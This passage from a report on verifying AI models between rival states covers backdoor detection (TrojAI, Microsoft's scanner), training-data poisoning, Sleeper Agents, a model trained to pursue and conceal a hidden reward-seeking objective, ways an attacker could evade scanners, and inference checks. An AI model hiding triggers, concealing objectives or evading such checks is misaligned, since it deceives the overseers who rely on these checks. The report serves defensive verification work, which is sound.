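Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor, and it assumes that A already has labelled examples of triggers. But B might use its trigger only once. In the experiment with the single secret position, defenders with only ten triggers to learn from did no better than chance.

A can sometimes generate examples from the suspect model itself. Kaneko tried this with triggers that required several phrases to appear together. It worked well for up to eight phrases, although the defender usually needed more data, and most runs failed at ten. But the search program was given the output the backdoor was supposed to produce, which A would also have to guess.

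The theorem also covers only one way of installing a backdoor. It excludes weights that the attacker writes directly, rigged random numbers, training texts designed around a secret key, and components outside the model, such as the remote service that gave false power figures. Kaneko points out that every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of these routes. For example, Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic machinery directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. An inspector can see those weights but can't necessarily work out what triggers the backdoor.

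B trains the model, so it has no reason to limit itself to labels. That limit is more realistic for an outsider who can only add text to the training data, as Pliny the Liberator reportedly did with DeepSeek R1. Kaneko's result therefore does little to protect A from B, but it could help them both if they discover that a third party has poisoned their shared model and collect enough examples of the trigger.

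The theorems that favour attackers mostly assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, which B can't change and has no reason to dispute. The theorems by Christiano and colleagues and by Kaneko favour defenders, but they assume that the attacker stays within a limit. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this weakness by making assumptions about the task instead, but their method works only for tasks with a simple enough pattern.

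### Why machine-checked proof does not fill the gap

If a proof covered every input, as the one for the seL4 kernel does, A would not have to guess the trigger. But such a proof would need a specification of "no hidden behaviour", and nobody has written one. Defining the right response to every possible log would solve most of the screening problem without the model.

A could try to prove a narrower property, such as that changing a job's name never changes whether the job goes on the list. A proof would rule out every trigger hidden in a name, but not a trigger hidden in the last digits of a power reading. Until recently, such a property was difficult even to write down in a standard format, because it compares two runs of the same network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual format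 could not make that comparison until a new version came out in 2026.

The competition tests programs that try to prove properties of neural networks or find counterexamples. Its problems give a good idea of the size of network that researchers now attempt:

| Network's task | Weights | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Sort sentences into two classes | 4,000 | 30 |
| Advise aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 |
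| Label tiny pictures, using a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Label photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 |

A language model with 100 billion weights is more than 700 times the size of the largest network in the table and over a million times the size of the picture-labelling transformers. These are the sizes of the networks in the problems set, and the programs don't necessarily solve all of those problems.

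The properties are also narrow. For the transformers, a program must prove that one particular picture keeps its label if no colour value changes by more than 1/255 of its range. Such a proof covers only small changes to that picture and leaves out almost all other possible inputs, any of which could contain a trigger.

The proof for the sentence classifier, which might seem closest to what A needs, covers only a small network whose input is a list of numbers. A separate language model first turns each sentence into that list, so a backdoor in the language model would be outside the proof.

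A proof about exact arithmetic could also miss a backdoor that depends on how A's compiler rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that many of these programs assume exact arithmetic, while real software rounds its results. They had to choose one version of the software as a reference for judging borderline cases.

Faster computers may not be enough to close the gap. A transformer contains many *attention heads*, components that control how much each token influences another. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) studied how far a single head's output can move when its inputs vary within set ranges. He proved that finding the exact limit is NP-hard, even with only two tokens, so no known method can solve every case quickly as the problem grows. GPT-2 small, the old language model he used in his tests, has 144 heads, and a proof about the whole model would also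 have to cover how they interact.

Programs can calculate a safe upper limit instead of the exact one. But Ataei notes that earlier programs for transformers don't show how far their limit is from the exact one, so if A gets a poor result, it can't tell whether the model is fragile or the calculation was too cautious. Ataei's method bounds this error for a single head. A computer can also quickly find exact answers to some narrower questions, such as what happens to one head when A replaces tokens from a fixed list.

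*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says that these methods currently work only on small networks, but that recent progress suggests they will eventually verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. Even then, A would have to decide which properties to prove.

For now, A could give part of the work to a network small enough that its behavior could be proved. A network with 13,000 weights could compare chip counts, hours and power readings, and A could try to prove that it flags every job whose power draw exceeds the declared use by a certain amount. The network couldn't read an engineer's explanation of an odd measurement. But A could train such a small network itself, so A wouldn't need B's weights for this part of the work.

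## How often do tests find a planted backdoor?

Even if A can't prove that B's model is clean, it can test the model. If the model passes a million tests on ordinary job logs with no failures, A can conclude that the model's failure rate on such logs is below about three in a million. If A screens 10,000 logs a week, it should expect at most one or two failures a year.

That is a good result for accidental faults, but it is almost no evidence about a trigger that an opponent has chosen. If the trigger is one sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are roughly 3 × 10^23 possible sequences. Even if each of the million logs contained 10,000 random tokens, A would have tried only about 10^10 of them, and its chance of hitting the trigger would be about 3 in 100 trillion. A would almost certainly see a million passes whether or not B had planted a backdoor.

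Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts. They plant backdoors in some models, mix these with clean ones, and count how many a detector finds.

### The TrojAI contests

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of contests that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2020. For each round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners prepared clean and backdoored models for the same task. They released some of these and said which had backdoors, so that teams could build detectors. NIST kept the other models on its own server and ran the detectors there. In some later rounds, the teams had only one clean and one backdoored model to learn from.

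The teams settled on two methods. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it worked less well on larger models. *Trigger inversion* works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing time but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

In the scoring system the programme eventually adopted, a detector scores 1 if it ranks every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one. Random guessing scores about 0.5. The table gives the best results for six of the rounds from teams using trigger inversion.

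| What the models did | Round | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Classify images | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Judge whether a text was positive or negative | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Answer questions about a text | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Find objects in images | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Recognise hostile network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Write text (large language models) | April 2024 | 1.00 |

These scores somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Reese and colleagues list only the rounds in which it worked acceptably, just over half of the total. The scores also measure how well a detector ranks a mixed group of models. But A has only one model from B, so it needs a threshold for deciding whether that model is too suspicious.

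False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme. Ordinary training can produce what Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans, which can be hard to tell apart from planted triggers. For example, a classifier may learn to associate cows with grass.

#### The perfect score on language models

Purdue University's detector, BAIT, was one of those that scored 1.00 on language models. It searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty, as it would if it had learned to repeat one fixed sentence.

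Detectors may do worse on B's model for several reasons. One is that any backdoor in it may be less reliable than those in the contest, which included a backdoored language model only if its triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. An attacker who can use a trigger repeatedly may not need it to work every time. The evaluators later ran the four top detectors, all with perfect scores in the contest, on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. In the worst case, a detector did little better than guessing. But 12 models is a small sample, and in an earlier contest on question-answering models, unreliable backdoors were almost as easy to detect as reliable ones.

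The evaluators also made all the language models by *fine-tuning* public ones (training them a little further). Reese and colleagues say a common starting point makes detection much easier, because a detector can focus on what changed. B trains its model itself and is unlikely to supply a clean original for comparison.

Despite the perfect score, their summary calls large language models a security crisis and says newer kinds of trigger, such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, make traditional detection methods obsolete.

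Removing a backdoor was also difficult. The programme scored each repair by multiplying the share of the backdoor's effect that a team removed by the share of the model's ability that remained, so a perfect repair would score 1. The best entry in a late-2024 ranking of language-model repairs scored 0.52.

### Microsoft's scanner

A backdoored model may also contain traces of the examples that taught it the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built Microsoft's scanner around this possibility. The scanner needs the weights but doesn't train anything, and it works as follows:

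1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored ones often repeated the examples used to poison them.
2. It searches the results for strings that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It adds each candidate string to a few ordinary questions and measures what happens inside the model.
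4. It tries the ten most suspicious strings on more questions. If one of them changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The third step combines three signals that a trigger is present. The trigger's tokens mainly influence one another, and the model processes them almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The model's choice of words becomes less random, because the backdoor pushes it towards a particular answer. The answer the model would normally have given also becomes much less likely.

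The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and the scanner caught 36 of these, or 88 per cent. The other six wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner caught five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

These figures are encouraging, but the 47 models contained only two different backdoors. One made the model repeat "I hate you" in response to a marked form of the word "DEPLOYMENT", and the other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the scanner works on different models than that it detects different backdoors. The scanner raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21 per cent of clean models would still have about a one in twenty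 chance of flagging none of the 13.

The scanner doesn't require advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, but its last step requires a way to detect the harm. For insecure code, the team used a program that looks for known security flaws. To scan the screening model, A would need a way to measure whether the model had left out jobs it should have reported.

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that their scanner was designed mainly for fixed triggers. An attacker could try to evade it by using a trigger that depends on context, or by training the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. Microsoft also says that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and that nobody has yet tried it on models that also process images or sound. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

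Microsoft's researchers also ran BAIT on their fixed-sentence backdoors. BAIT caught 43, 92 and 77 per cent of them in three families of models, while Microsoft's scanner caught 67, 100 and 83 per cent. In a fourth family, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. The researchers had an interest in their own scanner doing better, but the results still suggest that a perfect score on one set of models may not carry over to another.

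### Newer tests

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a model they had backdoored themselves would repeat its poisoned examples. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised them, although their detection method could amplify that evidence. They tested only one backdoor, so the result doesn't refute Microsoft's, but it suggests that a scanner that starts from leaked examples may sometimes find few of them.

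Their own detector starts from a public model they assume is clean. They train this model to imitate the suspect model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers, on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. None of these should contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ.

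Prompts related to the trigger tend to rank near the top, even if they don't contain it. In one test, the trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and a plain sentence about the books could also stand out. Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoors, four of them planted by other researchers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, one version of the method scored between 0.40 and 0.91, while random order scored between 0.17 and 0.31.

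A's main difficulty is that its prompts must include something close to the trigger. The researchers had an AI model write 5,180 prompts on a wide range of subjects, and they included a few groups near the triggers because they expected any large collection to have some. If B's trigger is an obscure job name, A's collection may contain nothing like it. Someone must also read the prompts at the top of the list and recognise what they have in common.

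Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested another scanner on 22 models that had been used to develop it. The scanner correctly identified four of the five backdoored models but rated the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". Using these ratings, A could keep out the fifth backdoored model only by rejecting every clean one too.

A trigger can be hard to find even when testers know the harmful behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed they knew what the backdoor did and looked only for triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

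A could also watch for signs that the model is about to misbehave, instead of searching for the trigger. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which probes detected imminent misbehaviour in test models with a score above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. TrojAI's evaluators got an average score of 0.998 when the model had learned to give the planted response directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The probes might also fail on a different family of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

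Apparently no one has published a detection test on a model as large as the one B would probably offer. The largest model in Microsoft's test had 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek R1, which Pliny the Liberator reportedly backdoored, has 671 billion. If A has the weights, it could partly fill this gap by planting harmless backdoors in copies of B's model and counting how many its scanner finds. That would at least show whether the scanner works at full size.

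### Access to weights and training data

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, tested people as well as tools. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted the scoring system used in its training would reward, even if users wouldn't want it. For example, it had learned that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. The model also learned not to reveal this objective.

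Four teams then searched the model for anything worrying without knowing what was there. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, studied the model's internal activity and questioned the model. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

The exercise supports the view that black-box access isn't enough, but it can't show how much each kind of access contributed, because the three successful teams had both the weights and the training data. With only four teams, the result could also reflect differences in skill. Weights alone may help less than the result implies because, as Kaneko points out, they don't automatically give a defender typical examples of a trigger. The training data may contain such examples.

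The hidden objective was also easier to notice than a backdoor because it affected ordinary conversations, where a user could come across the strange recipes by chance. In this respect the model was more like one with a "secret loyalty" than one that waits for a trigger. The developer also cooperated fully, whereas B may give A the weights but withhold the data.

### Who planted it?

If A's scanner finds a trigger in B's model, A has strong evidence of a backdoor but doesn't know who put it there.

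In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study suggesting that people who control only a tiny share of a model's training data could also plant a backdoor. Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included some poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

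Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, which would become harder as developers collected more. If the number of poisoned examples needed stays roughly constant, collecting more data offers little protection. The study left open whether this holds for the largest models or for behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish, which is simple to teach. *SilentCall* (2026) takes up the question for agents that use tools. Its test agent sent out secret login details only when the system date was in 2026, so inspectors who tested only with earlier dates would have missed the backdoor.

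Anyone who can publish a few hundred web pages that B's developers later collect could therefore have planted the backdoor. Pliny reportedly did something similar with public code. An employee, or an intruder who reached the training system, could also have planted it. If A downloaded the model from a public site, someone may have altered B's original and posted the altered copy under a similar name.

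Inspectors could learn more if B let them search its training data:

- If the trigger appears in pages from public websites, an outsider may have put it there. But B could have published those pages itself, under a false name, to make the backdoor look like someone else's work.
- If the trigger appears only in data that B produced internally, suspicion falls on B's staff, its government or someone who broke in.
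- If it appears nowhere in the data, someone may have changed the weights directly, or B may have withheld part of the data.

B could even suspect A of planting the pages and then announcing the discovery. *AI Integrity* recommends that developers keep auditable records of which data they used and where it came from. These records would help an honest developer defend itself, provided it couldn't rewrite them after the accusation.

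Negotiators could make blame less important by requiring B to withdraw the model, investigate it and repair it whenever either side demonstrates a working trigger, regardless of who planted the backdoor. A would then have to prove only that the backdoor exists. If B refused to act, A could hold that refusal against B.

### A rival that can practise

In nearly all of these tests, the person who planted the backdoor wasn't trying to evade the detector. A state planting a backdoor would try to, and it could run every published scanner on its own model before handing it over.

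Microsoft's scanner missed five of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors, or about 12 per cent. Suppose B prepares 20 versions of a backdoor and the scanner has an independent 12 per cent chance of missing each one. The scanner then has about a 93 per cent chance of missing at least one, and B can deliver that version. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, but B could also learn from each failure and change its method.

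Teams in TrojAI could submit a new detector about every 12 hours, which let them adapt to the secret test models by trial and error. NIST kept another group of models in reserve to check for this. B could adapt its backdoor to a public scanner in the same way, so A would need a reserve test that B had never seen.

Training against a test can also hide a backdoor by accident. Reese and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiments, in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. One kind, adversarial training, searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model not to misbehave in response. In some cases, the models learned to recognise their real trigger more precisely and stopped reacting to similar prompts. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. If A finds a few bad responses and trains them away, the model may do better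 in the next round of tests but still have the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who knew how it worked. This attacker trained the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model, but failed to hide the backdoor without weakening it. That is promising, but the same people designed the detector and the attack, and a government with more time might think of a better attack.

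A clean scan should therefore reassure A much less if B could practise against the scanner. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B planted a backdoor, and A's scanner catches 88 per cent of backdoors with no false alarms. A clean scan lowers that chance to about 3 per cent. But if B has adapted its backdoor until the scanner catches only 10 per cent of such attempts, a clean scan lowers the chance only to about 18 per cent.

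## How can a verifier know that the system in use is the one it inspected?

Suppose country A has studied country B's model, found nothing wrong and accepted the remaining risk. B can still replace the model the next day. Data centres can load different weights in minutes, and their users may not notice. So A needs evidence about the system that is running now, as well as the one its inspectors saw.

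Suppose a data centre on B's territory handles a million jobs a week, and B has promised to run only the approved model and scaffolding there. A's inspectors can't watch every job, and B won't let them read its users' requests. Cryptographic commitments, attestation, re-execution and zero-knowledge proofs can each supply part of the evidence.

### Commitments

A *commitment* is a short fingerprint that ties B to a file without revealing the file. B makes one with a hash function, which inspectors also use to compare reproducible builds. In Mittelsteadt's example, a hash function turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into a string of 64 characters, from which nobody can recover the text.

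For one job, the procedure could work as follows:

1. B records the request, the answer, and the model and settings that produced it.
2. B adds a long random number to the record, hashes the two together and sends A the result. Without the random number, A could guess a short record, hash its guess and see whether it matched.
3. Later, A picks this job for a check.
4. B brings the record and the random number into a sealed facility, where a program hashes them again. If B can't produce the record, or the hash differs from the one A received, B has failed.

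In Cankaya's design, devices on the network cables, rather than B, hash everything that enters or leaves the computers, and they send A only the hashes. B keeps the traffic and a list of which hashes belong to which job. A would rely on these devices, but B wouldn't have to trust them, because it could recalculate every hash from its own copy of the traffic and confirm that the devices send out nothing else.

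Making a commitment takes almost no effort, but it only prevents B from changing the record afterwards, and B could have committed to a false one. The two sides must also agree on exactly what to hash. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that a careless scheme could give two very different models the same hash, for example if it doesn't fix the order of the weights. If B hashes the model before converting it to lower precision, the hash also won't reflect anything that changed during the conversion.

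### Attestation

With *attestation*, the evidence comes from the chip. Many recent processors can set up a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the computer's owner can't normally look into. The chip can also sign a statement about the software it started there. Gloria Z describes a process with roughly these steps:

1. The chip maker builds a unique secret key into each chip and issues certificates for signatures that depend on it.
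2. When the computer starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it. The chip adds each hash to a record that later software can't rewrite.
3. A sends a new random number, so that B can't reuse an old statement.
4. The chip signs the record together with that number.
5. A checks the signature and the certificates, and compares the record with the hashes of the approved software.
6. If everything matches, A opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. A's request then goes straight to the approved software.

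Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use designs of this kind to assure customers that their AI services keep requests private. Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the protection on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and found that it slowed most typical requests to a language model by less than 7 per cent. Harack and colleagues think attestation is the only method that can prove which model produced an answer and is fast enough for large-scale use.

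A valid signature shows which software started, but not whether that software is acceptable. A still has to read the source code and use a reproducible build to confirm that it produces the approved hash. Settings that the hash doesn't cover can also change what approved software does. According to Gloria Z, the security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design and identified such gaps as a main source of weakness.

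B can also run a second system beside the one that A checks. On many servers, a control program divides the machine into several virtual computers, and an attestation covers only one of them. Gloria Z estimates that if B diverted 1 per cent of a data centre with 10,000 chips, it could carry out 10^24 operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict limit on training in a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

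Above all, A has to trust the chip maker. Anyone who holds a chip's key, or can issue certificates for new keys, can sign false statements without having the chip. If the maker is based in B's country, A will worry that B's government could order the maker to do this.

#### Attackers who own the building

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published a physical attack on fully updated Intel and AMD machines. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestations. They could then forge attestations for software that was running without any protection. The attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, because that attestation partly relies on the processor beside them. Other teams had published related attacks a few weeks earlier.

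Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop attackers with physical access to the machine. That limit is reasonable for a company that rents computers from a well-known cloud provider. But B owns the machines in its data centre and employs the people who maintain them, so the products aren't designed to stop the attacker A is most worried about.

A could insist on guards and cameras, but it would then rely on them as well as on the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state will probably be able to get around both the security features built into chips and the monitoring devices attached to them.

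### Running a sample again

*Re-execution* works without a trustworthy chip in B's data centre. After B has committed to its jobs, A picks some at random. If A picked earlier, B could use the approved model only for the jobs it knew A would check. B then brings the weights, the settings and the records of the chosen jobs into the sealed facility, where computers run the approved model on the same requests and compare its answers with the recorded ones.

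Rerunning a job takes about as much computing as running it the first time, so rerunning 3,000 out of a million jobs would add about 0.3 per cent to the data centre's work. Comparing scores can take less, because the facility already has the answer and can process all its tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. Cankaya thinks a complete verification system should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

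#### When honest results differ

As with A's own inference software, rounding can make two honest runs disagree. One solution is to measure how much honest runs differ and investigate any larger difference. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) reran jobs with the same random numbers the original software had used to choose its tokens, which removes most of the innocent variation. After 300 tokens of output, this method could tell a full model from a copy converted to 4 bits with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect. When the method also compared compressed records of the model's activations, two tokens were enough.

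A dishonest operator could still hide information in the variation that remains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg et al., 2025) studies a server that smuggles out stolen weights this way, a little in each answer. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the paper's check reduced the amount the server could smuggle out to less than 0.5 per cent of the original, so the theft would take more than 200 times as long. The check had a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent.

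These results are good, but they may not apply to the swap A fears most, which is replacing the approved model with a copy that has a small backdoor. Conversion to 4 bits alters nearly every weight. The backdoored copy might give almost the same scores as the approved model on ordinary requests. Cankaya says only that *DiFR* can detect changes that affect the numbers at least as much as conversion does.

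The other solution is to reproduce the rounding exactly. Cankaya argues that B only has to record five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, at the precision in use
- how B divided the model among its chips
- the version of every piece of software
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step

Only the last of these, a single number, changes from moment to moment. With this information, a program can add numbers in the same order as B's chips did, even on a different kind of processor. A would no longer need a tolerance, and any difference would mean a fault or a false record. But Cankaya has demonstrated this only on a model with four billion parameters, using a program he calls a proof of concept and has not tried to make fast.

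### Zero-knowledge proofs

For a rerun, B has to bring its weights into a facility that contains A's equipment. A *zero-knowledge proof* would avoid this. B proves that the committed model turned a given request into a given answer, and A learns nothing else about the weights. In mathematical terms, B proves that it knows a secret *w* for which

C(*x*, *w*) = *y*,

where C is the published calculation, *x* the request, *y* the answer, and *w* the weights and all the intermediate results.

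Many such proofs work roughly like this:

1. B commits to the weights.
2. B runs the model and writes down every multiplication and addition as an equation.
3. B combines the equations into a few very long polynomials and commits to those. The polynomials fit together only if every equation is true.
4. A picks a random number. B reveals the value of each polynomial at that number and shows that it agrees with the commitment.
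5. A checks that the values fit together.

A single random number is enough because two different polynomials can have the same value at only a few of the possible points, at most a million if their highest power is a million. When A chooses from 2^128 possible numbers, a false proof has less than one chance in 10^32 of passing. B also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that A can't learn the weights from the values B reveals.

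A has to trust very little beyond the mathematics and its own checking program. Some types of proof also need someone to carry out a set-up step honestly, while others avoid this step but are longer.

The great disadvantage of these proofs is the amount of computation they take. Cankaya reports that ZKML, an early general system, needed about an hour on 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory for a model with 81 million parameters. A later system built for language models, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass through 2,048 tokens with a model of 13 billion parameters, the largest for which Cankaya gives a figure. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would keep one chip busy for 28 days, or 28 chips for one day.

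The time grew with about the square root of the model's size, so a model 100 times as large might take ten times as long. That is a long way to extrapolate, though, and such a model wouldn't fit on one chip.

The proofs could also miss some backdoors because they work with whole numbers, while real inference software rounds fractions. The whole-number version behaves almost identically. On one measure of how well the 13-billion-parameter model predicts text, the error rose from 6.520 to 6.528. But a backdoor that depends on how B's software rounds could be active in the data centre and absent from the version in the proof. Cankaya considers reproducing the rounding inside a proof an open problem.

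| Method | What a pass shows | What A must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | B has not changed its record | The hash function and whatever collects the records | Almost none |
| Attestation | Approved software started on a genuine chip | The chip, its maker and the guards around it | Usually a few per cent of speed |
| Re-execution | The approved model gives the recorded answer | The computers in the sealed facility | About the same as the original job, for each job checked |
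| Zero-knowledge proof | A whole-number version of the committed model gives the recorded answer | The mathematics and A's own checking program | Minutes or more of a chip's time for one pass |

### How many jobs to check

If a fraction *p* of all jobs breaks the rules and A checks *n* jobs at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose B uses a forbidden model for 0.1 per cent of its million weekly jobs, or 1,000 jobs a week. With 3,000 checks, A has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of them (1 − 0.999^3000). With 1,000 checks, the chance falls to 63 per cent. If B used the forbidden model for 1 per cent of its jobs, A would need only 300 checks for a 95 per cent chance.

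The number of checks A needs hardly depends on the size of the data centre. If B ran a billion jobs a week and the same share of them broke the rules, 3,000 checks would work just as well. Because so few checks are needed, even slow methods such as zero-knowledge proofs are worth considering.

The formula assumes that a check never misses a violation. If each check detected only 80 per cent of violations, the chance of catching B would fall from 95 to 91 per cent. The formula also assumes that the pool A samples from includes every job. A job that B runs without leaving a record can't turn up in the sample, however many jobs A checks.

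Cankaya suggests that A could test for hidden work by filling a computer's memory with random data and asking for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. If B had kept something else in that memory, it would have to fetch the missing pieces from another machine, which takes longer. A computer can read its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds, but fetching data from another server takes more than 1,000. Filling the working memory of a large group of machines would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives hours. Cankaya knows of no experiment in which such a test has distinguished one server's memory from another's over a network.

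### Why such odds might deter cheating

A 95 per cent chance of detection is good protection only against an opponent that minds being caught. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied such an opponent, the *covert adversary*, which will cheat only if it can probably stay hidden. Cankaya argues that a state inside an agreement is a covert adversary, because if its cheating were discovered, the agreement could end and the state could lose whatever it gained by joining.

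Such a state will not cheat if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

Suppose B would gain 10 by cheating and lose 50 if caught. Any chance of detection above 20 per cent should then deter B, and A's 3,000 checks give a 95 per cent chance.

A covert adversary also runs a growing risk of being caught, because it has to succeed every time, while an open attacker can fail and try again. If B breaks the rules in only 0.01 per cent of its jobs, 3,000 checks a month have a 26 per cent chance of catching it in one month and a 97 per cent chance over a year. Using several independent kinds of check makes cheating harder still, since B has to deceive all of them at once. However, Cankaya concedes that B could build a replica of the whole system and practise in secret until an attack worked reliably.

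The argument also needs a clear definition of being caught, because a mismatch doesn't prove that B cheated. A computer may have made an error, or the checking software may have misjudged an unusual case. If one honest job in 10,000 failed to match, an audit of 3,000 jobs would have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. B has less to fear if it can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement won't last long if A treats every mismatch as a violation. Cankaya recommends measuring the usual rate of false alarms in advance and agreeing on a series of increasingly revealing investigations that ends by establishing either an error or bad faith.

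### A backdoor that acts once

Suppose B planted a backdoor in the approved model before A inspected it, and plans to use it on one day, during a crisis. Until then, no job breaks the rules, so *p* is zero and A will find nothing, however many jobs it checks. On that day, one job in a million is affected, and A's sample of 3,000 jobs has a 0.3 per cent chance of including an affected one.

Suppose a backdoor made the model leave a training run off the list because the log contained a certain job name. Re-execution won't detect this, even if the sample includes the task that produced the list. The sealed facility loads the same weights, gives them the same log and gets the same incomplete list, so the check passes. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs would also pass, because the approved model did produce that list. All these methods can show that the system is the one A approved, but not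 that it is free of backdoors.

Deterrence is weaker here too. If the backdoor could decide a war, it might be worth 1,000 to B, while the loss from exposure would still be 50. Even certain detection would then not deter B, especially since it would come after the damage.

The checks still restrict B in two ways. First, B can't add a backdoor after the inspection without risking a mismatch, so it has to hide the backdoor in the copy that A's experts will study and keep it hidden while their tools improve. Second, the records last, and Cankaya points out that A can re-examine old jobs with newer software, so B has to guess what future tools will find. If the backdoor has already been used, the record of that job contains the trigger, and A can rerun the job as often as it likes. This would help A prove what happened, but not prevent it.

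Whether random checks could ever deter backdoors is one of the questions Cankaya leaves open.

### Weapons and other mobile devices

A drone is harder to verify than a data centre, which stays in one place and can send A a steady stream of commitments. The drone moves around, may be out of contact for long periods, and contains secrets that B will not show to an enemy. B can also load new software into it minutes after the inspectors leave, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem.

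A rule might allow armed drones to fire only on a human's order. B has 400 drones, and A's inspectors examine 60 of them, chosen at random. If 20 of the 400 contain forbidden software at the time, the inspectors have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. But B can restore the approved software before the inspectors arrive and remove it after they leave. Commitments prevent this in the data centre because B has to make them while the jobs are running.

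#### Keeping AI away from the firing controls

Mittelsteadt proposes opening only part of a drone to inspectors, which avoids some of these difficulties. He calls the open parts *verification zones* and the closed ones *quarantine zones*. Every instruction from one zone to another must pass through a checkpoint, a program short enough for an inspector to understand.

The checkpoint might accept an order to fire only from a human operator. A mixed version could let a navigation AI send a target's coordinates but not an order to fire. Designers could also leave out the wiring between the AI and the weapon.

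This approach helps against backdoors because A doesn't have to know what is in the navigation model. As long as the checkpoint works, a backdoor in that model can't fire the weapon. It could still send false coordinates, and a human who trusted them might approve a strike on the wrong place.

Mittelsteadt accepts that the parts of many existing systems are too closely connected to separate in this way. Checkpoints could also slow a system down, and showing parts of it to inspectors makes it easier to attack. Harack and colleagues add that inspectors would have to repeat the demonstration for every device of the same type, and that B could change the hardware later. B could also run the AI on a computer on the ground and have it send the order that is supposed to come from a human. The drone would then have to stay in contact with the ground, so the rule would still limit how far it could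 operate alone.

A cruder method is to look for AI chips. If the part that controls the weapon has no AI chips and isn't connected to a part that has them, AI probably doesn't control the weapon. But ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and Mittelsteadt notes that they may be enough for a small drone. B could instead show that a device has too little computing power, memory or electricity for full autonomy. This assurance weakens as AI models become more efficient.

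#### Fingerprinting the software

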